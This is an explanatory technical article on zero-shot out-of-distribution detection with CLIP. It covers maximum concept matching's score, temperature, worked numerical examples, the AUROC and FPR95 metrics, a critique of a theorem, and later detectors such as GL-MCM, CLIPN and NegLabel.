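# Maximum concept matching and other zero-shot out-of-distribution detectors: how they score images and how attacks change the scores

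## What is a zero-shot out-of-distribution detector?

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of classes, and an out-of-distribution detector decides whether an image belongs to any class on that list. Most older detectors start from a classifier trained on images of the listed classes. A zero-shot detector needs no images of those classes, only their names and a model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, that already matches images with text.

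*Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) uses airplanes, trains, dogs and cats as its example classes. A classifier for these four classes computes a number for each one and returns the class with the largest number. It therefore labels a photograph of a horse as a dog, or perhaps a cat, and the label looks exactly like the one for a real dog or cat. An out-of-distribution detector would flag the horse photograph before anyone acted on that label.

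An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes on the task's list, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. The terms come from an older definition, under which an image was OOD if it came from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this definition no longer works because CLIP's training data cover too much to usefully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), therefore defines both terms by the task's list of classes. CLIP's training data almost certainly include many horses, but a horse is OOD for the four-class task until someone adds "horse"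 to the list.

Miyai and colleagues call a method "zero-shot" only if it uses no ID images, either in training or at test time. Extra training on unrelated images is allowed. Usage has since loosened. In *CLASP*, Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) call their detector for medical images zero-shot, although it falls outside the stricter definition because they fit a statistical model to unlabelled ID images, 1,815 of them in their tissue-slide test.

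### How CLIP puts a name to an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) from two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature, or embedding. The text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the common version CLIP-B/16.

Training makes the two kinds of list comparable. The researchers collected 400 million images from the internet, along with the accompanying text. Each training step encodes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes how well every image matches every text. Only N of these N × N comparisons are between true pairs. The training procedure then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs match better and mismatched pairs match worse, which is why the method is called "contrastive". This produces a shared feature space where a photograph of a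 dog and the words "a photo of a dog" lie close together.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image feature *v* and the text feature *t*:

$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each phrase into a feature, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose feature has the highest cosine similarity to the image's feature. This requires no training for the task, and a new task requires only a new list of class names. This convenience has kept CLIP the standard base for detectors. *Respecting Modality Gap* (2026), for example, still uses CLIP-B/16 by default in its experiments.

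### Why a broad model still needs a way to answer "none of these"

Such broad training does not solve the problem of the horse. The horse's feature probably lies nearer to "a photo of a horse" than to any of the four phrases on the list, but the classification step compares it only with those four. Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree that CLIP labels as a bird.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through six vision-language models twice, first with the names of all thousand ImageNet classes and then with the name of the image's own class removed, so that every answer in the second run was wrong. Low confidence was only a weak sign of a wrong answer. With a confidence threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers from the first run, only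 46.2% of all the answers above the threshold were correct, compared with about 38% if every answer were accepted. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept only 3.4% of the correct ones.

This is a hard test because, with a thousand classes, a close relative of the missing one often remains on the list. A horse among airplanes and trains should be easier to spot than one breed of dog among a hundred others. Still, the obvious fixes do not work well. When Miller and colleagues added more and more class names to the list, the models made more mistakes on the original task. According to Miyai and colleagues, the developers of two later detectors report that phrases such as "not a photo of a dog" fail to capture what sets OOD images apart. A separate rule is therefore needed to reject these images.

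### A score and a threshold

That rule has two parts. A score *S* assigns each image *x* a number, higher for images that look more like members of the listed classes, and a threshold λ cuts the scores in two:

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

An image that passes then gets its class label in the usual way. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute *S*. MCM, for example, uses the image's cosine similarities to the class names. The usual choice of λ lets 95% of ID images pass. Choosing λ this way requires a sample of ID images, so a detector whose score is zero-shot may still need some images from the task before deployment.

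Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors, because a detector that rejects every image is 99% accurate when 99 in 100 images are OOD. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

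The second common measure, FPR95, does depend on a threshold. It is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. "FPR" stands for false positive rate. "Positive" means ID by convention, so a false positive is an OOD image accepted as ID, such as a horse accepted as a dog.

The following invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the two measures can part ways.

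| | Ten ID images | Ten OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 78, 20 | 60, 57, 54, 51, 48, 45, 42, 39, 36, 33 |
| Detector B | 95, 92, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 50, 48 | 70, 67, 64, 61, 58, 40, 37, 34, 31, 28 |

Ten ID and ten OOD images make 100 ID-OOD pairs. With detector A, nine ID images outscore every OOD image and the one scoring 20 outscores none, so the ID image scores higher in 90 pairs and the AUROC is 90%. With detector B, eight ID images outscore every OOD image and the two scoring 50 and 48 outscore five each, so the AUROC is also 90%.

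With ten ID images, no threshold can accept exactly 95%, so we set λ to accept nine. For detector A, λ is then 78 and no OOD image passes. For detector B, λ is 50 and five OOD images pass, a false positive rate of 50%. If λ must accept all ten ID images, detector B does better. Detector A has to lower λ to 20 and accepts every OOD image, while detector B lowers it to 48 and still accepts only five. AUROC is the same in every case.

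Real detectors can also have similar AUROC even when one is clearly better at the 95% threshold, as with two methods in *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical records. Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are in practice. A false positive rate of 10% is a minor problem when OOD images are rare, but it becomes serious when they make up most of the input.

Another measure, the false negative rate FNR95, is used for attacks. It is the share of attacked ID images that the detector rejects at the threshold where it accepts 95% of clean ID images. Suppose an attacker alters the ten ID images of detector A and their scores drop to 85, 79, 70, 66, 61, 55, 52, 47, 40 and 18. With λ still at 78, the detector rejects eight of them, so the false negative rate rises from 10% to 80%.

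Inkawhich and colleagues also compute AUROC between clean and attacked ID images, where a high value is bad for the detector because it means the attack has lowered the scores of images that do belong to the ID classes. In the example, the clean image scores higher in 86 of 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 86%.

### Perturbations, budgets and the attacker's access

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to change a model's output. An attacker can use one to lower an ID image's score below λ, so that the OOD detector rejects an image the system should have classified. FNR95 measures the success of this attack. An attacker can also raise an OOD image's score above λ, so that the system accepts it as a member of some class. FPR95 on the altered images measures the success of this second attack.

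The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change every value in the image by the full amount, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Papers write this as an ℓ∞ constraint, with the budget as ε. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but also more visible. Inkawhich and colleagues use 16/255 as their default for attacks on ID images, and a result at that budget can't be used to predict what happens at 1/255.

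In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the target model and can compute its gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel value would shift the result. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that shifts the result as intended, recomputes the gradients, and repeats. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one or more other models and then applies the altered image to the target, hoping it will mislead that model too. Inkawhich and colleagues call this the "blackbox" setting. That term can also cover attackers who send the target many queries and use its outputs, and NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute, puts black-box evasion and transferability under separate headings.

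### From maximum softmax probability to CLIP

The oldest score in this line of work is also the simplest. A conventional classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs z₁, …, z_K for the K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, as the score. It can be a badly wrong measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. Because its ranking of inputs was useful even when the probability itself was misleading, maximum softmax probability became the baseline for later detectors.

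The zero-shot version dates from 2021, when Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP two lists of names, one for the ID classes and one for the classes they expected among the outliers. They applied a softmax across both lists and used the total probability on the ID names as the score. In their hard test, the ID images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes, and the outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has ten different but similar classes. With the ID names alone, AUROC was 69.49%. Adding the ten outlier names raised it to 94.68%, well above the previous best of about 85% from methods that had trained on the ID images. The researchers also tried a version of the task by eye and estimated human performance at 96%. On an easier test, with photographs of house numbers as the outliers, adding the single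 word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

Those gains depend on knowing in advance what the outliers will be. Someone who can name every unwanted object needs a detector much less, and Miyai and colleagues call the approach infeasible for real applications for this reason. The following year, Ming and colleagues returned to using only the ID names and tried to improve detection by changing how the score scales the similarities.

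## How does maximum concept matching compute its score?

MCM starts in the same way as ordinary CLIP classification and then turns the cosine similarities into a single score. Ming and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity *s*ᵢ(*x*) between the image *x* and each of the K class names, written into the prompt "this is a photo of a ⟨class name⟩". The text features of these prompts are the "concept vectors" that give the method its name.
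2. Divide every cosine by a number τ, the temperature, and apply a softmax. The default is τ = 1, which leaves the cosines as they are.
3. Take the largest of the K softmax values. This is the MCM score.
4. Compare the score with the threshold λ. An accepted image gets the label of the class with the highest cosine.

The first three steps in one formula are:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

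An older way to represent a class is to average the features of many images of it. Ming and colleagues tested this with the same image encoder and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature lies from a class average while allowing for how the features spread. With the thousand ImageNet classes as ID, this method's average AUROC was 73.14%, compared with 90.77% for MCM. It also needs images of every class and an estimate of the features' covariance, which is unreliable when there are few images.

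### A worked example with 100 classes

Suppose the list has 100 classes, and an ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own class and 0.20 with each of the other 99. These invented numbers are realistic, since Ming and colleagues report that CLIP's cosines nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^0.30 gives

$$S = \frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30} + 99\,e^{0.20}} = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,e^{-0.10}} \approx 0.01104$$

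For an OOD image whose best cosine is 0.23, with the other 99 again at 0.20, the exponent becomes −0.03 and the score is about 0.01030.

If all 100 cosines were equal, every softmax value would be 0.01. This is the lowest possible score, because the largest of 100 numbers that add up to one can't be smaller than 0.01. With K cosines, the lowest possible score is 1/K. Both images score just above 0.01, and with a threshold of 0.0107, the detector would accept the first and reject the second.

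A score of 0.011 does not mean the image has a 1.1% chance of belonging to the class. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so the scores' very narrow range does not affect either metric.

### What the temperature changes

The usual CLIP classifier multiplies each cosine by a scale factor that the model learned in training, as does *COOkeD* (2025), a detector that combines CLIP with two other classifiers. The factor is about 100 in OpenAI's released models, equivalent to a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, the two images in the example score 0.996 and 0.169, which look much more like probabilities.

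The choice of temperature never changes which class comes first for a given image, so it has no effect on the label. It can change which of two images scores higher, as in this second invented example, again with 100 classes:

| | Best cosine | Other cosines | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | one at 0.29, 98 at 0.20 | 0.01103 | 0.729 |
| Image B | 0.26 | 99 at 0.20 | 0.01061 | 0.803 |

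Image A could be a photograph of a listed dog breed that closely resembles another listed breed, and image B could be an OOD image that vaguely resembles one class. At τ = 1, all the other classes count almost equally in the sum, so one similar breed makes little difference. At τ = 0.01, the 98 distant classes contribute almost nothing, so the similar breed alone lowers image A's score below image B's.

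Performance varies little once the temperature τ is high enough. Ming and colleagues found similar results for every τ between 0.5 and 100. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested values from 0.001 to 2 on a variant of MCM and found that performance levelled off at about 0.1.

The same formula can do much worse at CLIP's own scale. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, compared the two settings on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. FPR95 was 23% at τ = 1 and 77% at CLIP's scale. The difference was smaller with the ImageNet classes as ID, at 61% and 68% respectively. This fits the example, since a list of 200 bird species contains many similar classes.

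### Why the softmax helps with CLIP

The softmax usually makes OOD detection worse with ordinary classifiers. These classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which falls as the softmax probability of the right class rises. Training therefore pushes the raw output for the right class far above the others. Ming and colleagues argue that applying a softmax to these outputs exaggerates the classifier's confidence and blurs the difference between ID and OOD images.

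Their results for a conventional classifier support this. They trained a linear layer on CLIP's image features to recognise the ImageNet classes. Scoring this classifier by maximum softmax probability gave an average FPR95 of 59.89%, while scoring it by energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs, gave 35.92%. When all the outputs rise by the same amount, the energy score rises but the softmax probabilities stay the same.

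CLIP learns from a different loss, which matches images with whole captions. Its features spread out over a sphere in 512 dimensions, where most points are about equally far from one another. An OOD image therefore tends to have similar cosines with all the concept vectors. An ID image's highest cosine is further above its average, but it may be no higher than an OOD image's. For example, an ID image might have a best cosine of 0.26 with the others at 0.16, while an OOD image has a best cosine of 0.27 with the others at 0.22. The plain maximum ranks the OOD image higher, but MCM ranks them correctly, scoring the ID image 0.01104 and the OOD image 0.01051.

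The softmax helps because its denominator compares the best cosine with all the others. Ming and colleagues describe it as magnifying the difference between ID and OOD images, but at τ = 1 it shrinks the difference numerically. In the first example, a difference of 0.07 between the best cosines became a difference of 0.0007 between the scores. Stretching or shrinking the scores doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95.

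To measure this benefit, Ming and colleagues removed the softmax and used the highest cosine similarity as the score. The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over their four OOD test sets with CLIP-B/16. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small subsets of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k.

| ID classes | With softmax (MCM) | Highest cosine only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74 | 69.08 |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60 | 13.93 |
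| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 2.22 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 1.86 | 2.37 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 1.70 | 0.14 |

The softmax makes a large difference on ImageNet-1k but almost none on cars, and on pets the plain maximum does better. Ming and colleagues call the pet results similar, which is fair because the absolute difference is small, but MCM accepts about twelve times as many OOD images there as the plain maximum does.

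Two other ways of using the remaining cosines did much worse than MCM on ImageNet-1k. The gap between the best and second-best cosine gave an FPR95 of 89.19%, probably because ImageNet has so many closely related classes that the second-best match is often similar to the right class. The variance of the cosines gave 78.11%.

### The theorem and its numerical check

Ming and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the softmax can't increase the false positive rate. Write *s*₍₁₎ for an image's highest cosine and *s*₍₂₎ for its second highest. Their assumption is that some number δ satisfies the following inequality for every OOD image, where the sum runs over all classes except the best one:

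$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne \hat{y}} \left( s_{(2)} - s_i \right) < \delta$$

For an OOD image, the second-highest cosine is at most δ above the average of all the cosines except the highest. If δ is small, the image matches every class except the best one about equally well.

Theorem 3.1 compares MCM at the threshold λ with the plain maximum at its own threshold, λ^wo ("wo" for "without softmax"). MCM's false positive rate is no higher than that of the plain maximum if the temperature τ is greater than

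$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda^{\text{wo}} + \delta - s_{(2)})}{K\lambda - 1}$$

The proof shows that, under this condition, every OOD image that passes MCM would also pass the plain maximum. It starts from the inequality eˣ ≥ 1 + x, from which it follows that any image accepted by MCM satisfies

$$s_{(1)} - \bar{s}_{\text{rest}} \;\ge\; \tau\,\frac{K - 1/\lambda}{K-1}$$

where s̄_rest is the average of the other K − 1 cosines. By the assumption, this average is above *s*₍₂₎ − δ for an OOD image. The highest cosine must therefore exceed *s*₍₂₎ − δ plus the right-hand side, and when τ is greater than T that total is greater than λ^wo.

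To check the condition on real data, Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as OOD. They estimated four values from plots of the scores: λ^wo ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, *s*₍₂₎ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011. These give

$$T \approx \frac{0.011 \times 99 \times (0.26 + 0.03 - 0.23)}{100 \times 0.011 - 1} = \frac{0.0653}{0.1} \approx 0.65$$

Since τ = 1 is greater than 0.65, they conclude that MCM is provably better than the plain maximum here. In the proof, an OOD image that passes MCM must have a best cosine at least 0.092 above the average of the rest. That average is above 0.20, so the best cosine is above 0.292 and the image also passes the plain maximum's threshold of 0.26.

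The result is very sensitive to the threshold λ. If λ were 0.0105 instead of 0.011, the denominator would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, T would rise to about 1.25, and the condition would fail at τ = 1. The condition stops holding when λ drops to about 0.01063, so the conclusion depends on the fourth decimal place of a value read off a figure. If the condition fails, MCM may still be better, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

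The check also treats *s*₍₂₎ as constant, although it varies between images. Even with λ = 0.011, an OOD image whose second-best cosine is 0.19 gives T ≈ 1.09, which is too high. An OOD image with one cosine of 0.25 and 99 of 0.15 has an MCM score of 0.01104, so MCM wrongly accepts it as in-distribution. The plain maximum, which doesn't use the softmax, correctly rejects this image because its best cosine is below the threshold of 0.26.

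Raising the temperature τ does not solve the problem, because all the scores move closer to 1/K and the threshold λ that accepts 95% of ID images moves with them. The term Kλ − 1 shrinks, so T grows roughly in proportion to τ. At high temperatures, the condition no longer depends on τ. It requires only that, for an ID image at the 95% threshold, the best cosine exceed the average of the rest by more than λ^wo + δ − *s*₍₂₎, or about 0.06. The ablation is therefore much better evidence that the softmax helps on ImageNet than the theorem is.

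### What the score measures

In July 2026 De la Jara and colleagues pointed out that MCM's score does not change when all the cosines move by the same amount. This property explains most of MCM's behaviour. Adding γ to every cosine multiplies each exponential by e^(γ/τ), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. In the worked example, cosines of 0.35 and 0.25 give the same score, 0.01104, as 0.30 and 0.20.

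They also give an approximation for temperatures much larger than the spread of the cosines. Let s̄ be the average of all K cosines and let *d*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − s̄, so that the *d*ᵢ add up to zero. Because a common shift makes no difference, the *d*ᵢ can replace the cosines in the formula. For small *d*ᵢ/τ, each exponential is approximately 1 + *d*ᵢ/τ. The K terms in the denominator then add up to about K, since the *d*ᵢ cancel out, and

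$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1 + d_{\max}/\tau}{K} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{K\tau}$$

In the worked example, the ID image's average cosine is 0.201, so its maximum is 0.099 higher. The approximation gives 0.01 + 0.00099 = 0.01099, and the exact score is 0.01104. For the OOD image, the approximation gives 0.010297, and the exact score is 0.010301.

At the default temperature, MCM ranks images almost exactly by how far the highest cosine similarity is above the average. When de la Jara and colleagues replaced MCM with the maximum minus the mean, FPR95 changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on their core benchmarks. Temperatures from 0.5 to 100 perform alike because, within this range, changing τ mainly multiplies each score's distance above its minimum possible value by the same factor for every image, which leaves their order almost unchanged.

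Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already objected that the softmax ignores the absolute size of a model's outputs. Their score, LogitGap, is the largest output minus the average of the others. When it covers all K classes, it equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between the maximum and the overall mean. It therefore ranks images in nearly the same way as MCM, and adding the same amount to every output changes neither score. They prove that LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's when the temperature τ exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 198 for 100 classes. At temperatures that high, the two rankings are practically identical, so any real improvement has to come from their refined version, which uses only the N highest outputs.

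### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues use the terms "level" and "sharpness" for two properties of an image's cosines. Level is the highest cosine, which shows how strongly the image matches its best class. Sharpness is the highest cosine minus the average, which shows how far the best class stands out from the rest. Neither can be calculated from the other. The plain maximum measures level, and MCM measures sharpness.

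A list of 200 bird species shows why this matters. A photograph of a listed sparrow matches all 200 phrases fairly well, because every phrase names a bird. A photograph of a car matches all of them badly, but one species name may happen to fit a little better than the others. Suppose the cosines are as follows:

| | Best cosine | Other 199 cosines | Level | Gap to the others | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
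| Sparrow (ID) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00526 |
| Car (OOD) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.00531 |

The plain maximum separates the two images easily. MCM gives the car the higher score.

De la Jara and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they ran both scores on all the images in their test. With the birds of CUB-200 as ID, average FPR95 was 26.1% for MCM and 3.0% for the plain maximum. With ImageNet-1k as ID, the order reversed, with 60.7% for MCM and 75.7% for the plain maximum. ImageNet covers animals, vehicles, tools, food and much else, so an ID image usually matches a few of the thousand names well and most of them poorly, which makes sharpness the better guide.

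Ming and colleagues reported a much lower FPR95 for MCM on CUB-200, 7.09%, mostly because the OOD images were different. On iNaturalist alone, the two groups' results are similar, at 9.83% and 10.5%. De la Jara and colleagues also used harder collections, and on the hardest one MCM accepted 47.2% of the OOD images. They did not remove OOD images whose categories might overlap with the listed birds, so some of these errors may be photographs of real ID species. However, both scores were tested on the same images, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the gap between them. Ming and colleagues' results for pets show a gap in the same direction, but they did not test CUB-200 without the softmax.

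The gap between MCM and the plain maximum also depends on the model. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the bird test with two newer image-text models, Google's SigLIP2 and Meta's PE-Core. With SigLIP2, MCM had an FPR95 of 21.2% and the plain maximum 2.0%. With PE-Core, the figures were 4.9% and 1.8%. A better model can therefore make up for much of what MCM leaves out, at least on birds.

### The length of the class list

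The lowest possible score with K classes is 1/K, so a threshold chosen for one list of classes doesn't work for a list of a very different length. If the best-matching class has a cosine of 0.30 and every other class has 0.20, the score is 0.01104 with 100 classes and 0.00111 with 1,000. With 1,000 classes, a threshold of 0.011 would reject every ordinary photograph.

Adding a single class name can change the detector's decision. Suppose an operator adds one class to the list of 100, and the ID image from the worked example has a cosine of 0.20 with the new name too. Its score falls from 0.01104 to 0.01093. If the threshold is still 0.011, the detector now rejects an image it accepted before, although neither the image nor its cosine with its own class has changed. The operator therefore has to set the threshold again after every change to the list.

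Longer lists also make the task itself harder. In Ming and colleagues' tests, MCM's average FPR95 was 0.33% with 10 ImageNet classes, 2.60% with 20, 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with all 1,000. The lists also differ in content, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length. The 10-class list, for instance, contains clearly distinct things such as a warplane, a bullfrog and a container ship.

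De la Jara and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They drew random subsets of the ImageNet classes, eight for each length, and kept the OOD images the same. As the list grew, the plain maximum fell further behind MCM, because each additional name gives an OOD image another chance to match something by accident, which raises its highest cosine. Part of MCM's advantage on ImageNet-1k therefore comes from the length of the class list rather than the kind of images in the dataset.

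### The wording of the prompt

MCM has no images of a class, so the prompt determines each concept vector. A user can reduce the influence of any one wording by encoding several prompts for each class and averaging their features. Ming and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-1k with five templates: "a photo of a ⟨class name⟩", "a blurry photo of a ⟨class name⟩", and three others for many, large and small objects. Average FPR95 fell from 38.17%, their result for the larger model CLIP-L/14 with the default prompt, to 35.23%.

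The 80 templates that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet classification did slightly worse than these five. Averaging adds no computation at test time, because the user can compute the averaged vectors in advance and still compares each image with only one vector per class.

Lee and colleagues compared the effect of changing the prompts with that of damaging the images. Their detector modifies MCM by adding phrases such as "an unrelated object" to the denominator, as many as there are class names, so that OOD images have something else to match. With CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset, its average AUROC on the four usual OOD test sets was 92.62%.

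They first added increasing amounts of common noise and blur to both ID and OOD images. AUROC stayed nearly level for most corruptions, even at high intensity. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, had a more noticeable effect. None of these corruptions was chosen to change the score, so the result does not show how the detector would respond to an attack.

The text perturbations replaced words in the class prompts with synonyms, paraphrased whole prompts and changed the sentence structure, but left the additional OOD phrases unchanged. The distance between each new set of prompts and the original in CLIP's feature space had a correlation of about −0.42 with the change in AUROC, which means that prompts further from the original tended to give worse detection.

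The correlation supports a weaker claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that detectors of this kind are highly sensitive to phrasing. Its square is about 0.18, so distance from the original wording accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in the AUROC changes. The correlation also does not show how large those changes were. Still, it is a reason to test several wordings on images from the task before choosing one, since two prompts that mean the same to a person can give the detector different concept vectors.

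## What do later detectors add to the score?

MCM compares a single feature for the whole image with the names of the ID classes. Later detectors also use other evidence, such as separate regions of the image, words from outside the class list, sample images of the ID classes, and images that arrive during use. Some of this evidence goes beyond what a strictly zero-shot detector may use.

### Regions of the image

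CLIP-B/16's image encoder computes features for a 14 × 14 grid of regions and combines them into one feature for the whole image, without using the class list. If the list contains "stretcher" but not "person", the feature for a photograph of a patient on a stretcher is still partly about the patient, which lowers its similarity to "stretcher". Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *GL-MCM* that most of ImageNet's stretcher photographs include people.

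Their detector, global-local maximum concept matching (GL-MCM), also compares each region *r* with the class names separately. Write *s*ᵢ,ᵣ for the cosine similarity between region *r* and class *i*. The local score is the highest softmax value over all classes and regions, and GL-MCM adds it to the ordinary MCM score with a weight *w*:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w \cdot \max_{i,r} \frac{e^{s_{i,r}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_{j,r}/\tau}}$$

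With ImageNet-1K as ID, average FPR95 was 42.74% for MCM, 73.59% for the local score alone and 35.25% for the weighted sum. The local score probably does badly alone because it is the highest of 196,000 values (196 regions times 1,000 classes), so an OOD image has many chances to match a class by accident. On Textures, a collection of surface patterns, the local score alone accepted 92.39% of the OOD images.

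Miyai and colleagues also built two tests from photographs that each contain objects of one ID class and at least one OOD class. GL-MCM lowered FPR95 from 73.96% to 62.21% on 5,000 MS-COCO images with 60 ID classes, and from 38.88% to 31.12% on 1,000 Pascal-VOC images with 14 ID classes. It still accepts 62% of OOD images in the MS-COCO test, which makes it a poor filter for crowded scenes.

GL-MCM needs nothing beyond the class names, so it is strictly zero-shot. The user does have to choose *w*, and the right value depends on the task. A higher *w* makes the detector more likely to accept a picture in which the ID object is small, which only some users will want. Miyai and colleagues used 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and 1 for the crowded scenes.

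### Words from outside the class list

Fort and colleagues showed that knowing the names of the expected outliers helps a great deal. Several later methods look for useful names without that knowledge. ZOC, from 2022, trains a text generator on top of CLIP's image encoder to propose names for what an image shows. This works on short class lists. With some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the rest as OOD, ZOC's AUROC was 93%, compared with 88% for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K, its FPR95 is 85.19%, far worse than MCM's. Miyai and colleagues suggest in their survey that the generator may fail to produce useful names when the ID list is very long. EOE, a 2024 method, instead prompts a large language model for likely outlier names and has an FPR95 of 30.09%.

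#### A second text encoder for "no"

Another approach is to compare the image with text saying that each class is absent. Ordinary CLIP can't do this reliably. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared photographs of dogs with phrases saying that a dog or a cat was present or absent, and the similarities for all four kinds of phrase overlapped.

The researchers gave CLIP a second text encoder for "no" phrases and trained it on CC-3M, a set of about three million captioned images. During training, a photograph of a dog should match "a photo without a cat" but not "a photo without a dog". The training also replaces the words "a photo without" with learned vectors, which can express absence better than handwritten phrases.

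For each class *i*, let *p*ᵢ be CLIP's usual softmax probability, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the "no" phrase fits the image better than the ordinary phrase. The better of CLIPN's two scores is

$$S_{\text{CLIPN}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,(1 - q_i)$$

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a horse a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", and the matching "no" probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The score is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. The 0.7 for "dog" adds only 0.07 to the score, because the "no" phrase for dogs fits the photograph better than the "dog" phrase does.

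Wang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 31.10% for CLIPN on ImageNet-1K, compared with 42.74% for MCM. Part of that gain may come from a different model. They used OpenCLIP's versions of CLIP, trained on another dataset, but copied MCM's result from Ming and colleagues, who used OpenAI's CLIP. The highest cosine alone has an FPR95 of 52.49% in Wang and colleagues' table and 69.08% in Ming and colleagues' tests, so Wang and colleagues' encoders and prompts gave better results even without CLIPN.

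CLIPN must be trained on a large set of captioned images, but it needs no images from the task. It is still zero-shot under the survey's definition.

#### Thousands of negative labels

NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this training. It takes words from WordNet, a large database of English, and keeps those whose text features have low cosine similarity to the features of the ID class names. The standard setup uses 10,000 of these words, called negative labels. If the ID classes are dogs and cats, the rule may well drop "horse" as too similar, but a photograph of a horse could still match "paddock" or "saddle".

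The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID names. NegLabel divides the negative labels at random into *B* groups, computes this share once for each group and averages the results. With *s*ᵢ for the image's cosine with ID class *i* and *n*ⱼ for its cosine with negative label *j*, the full score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j \in G_b} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

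where *G*_b is the *b*-th group. The temperature is usually 0.01, so the closest matches dominate each sum. Grouping limits the damage from an accidental match. If an ID image happens to resemble a single negative label, only one of the *B* shares falls.

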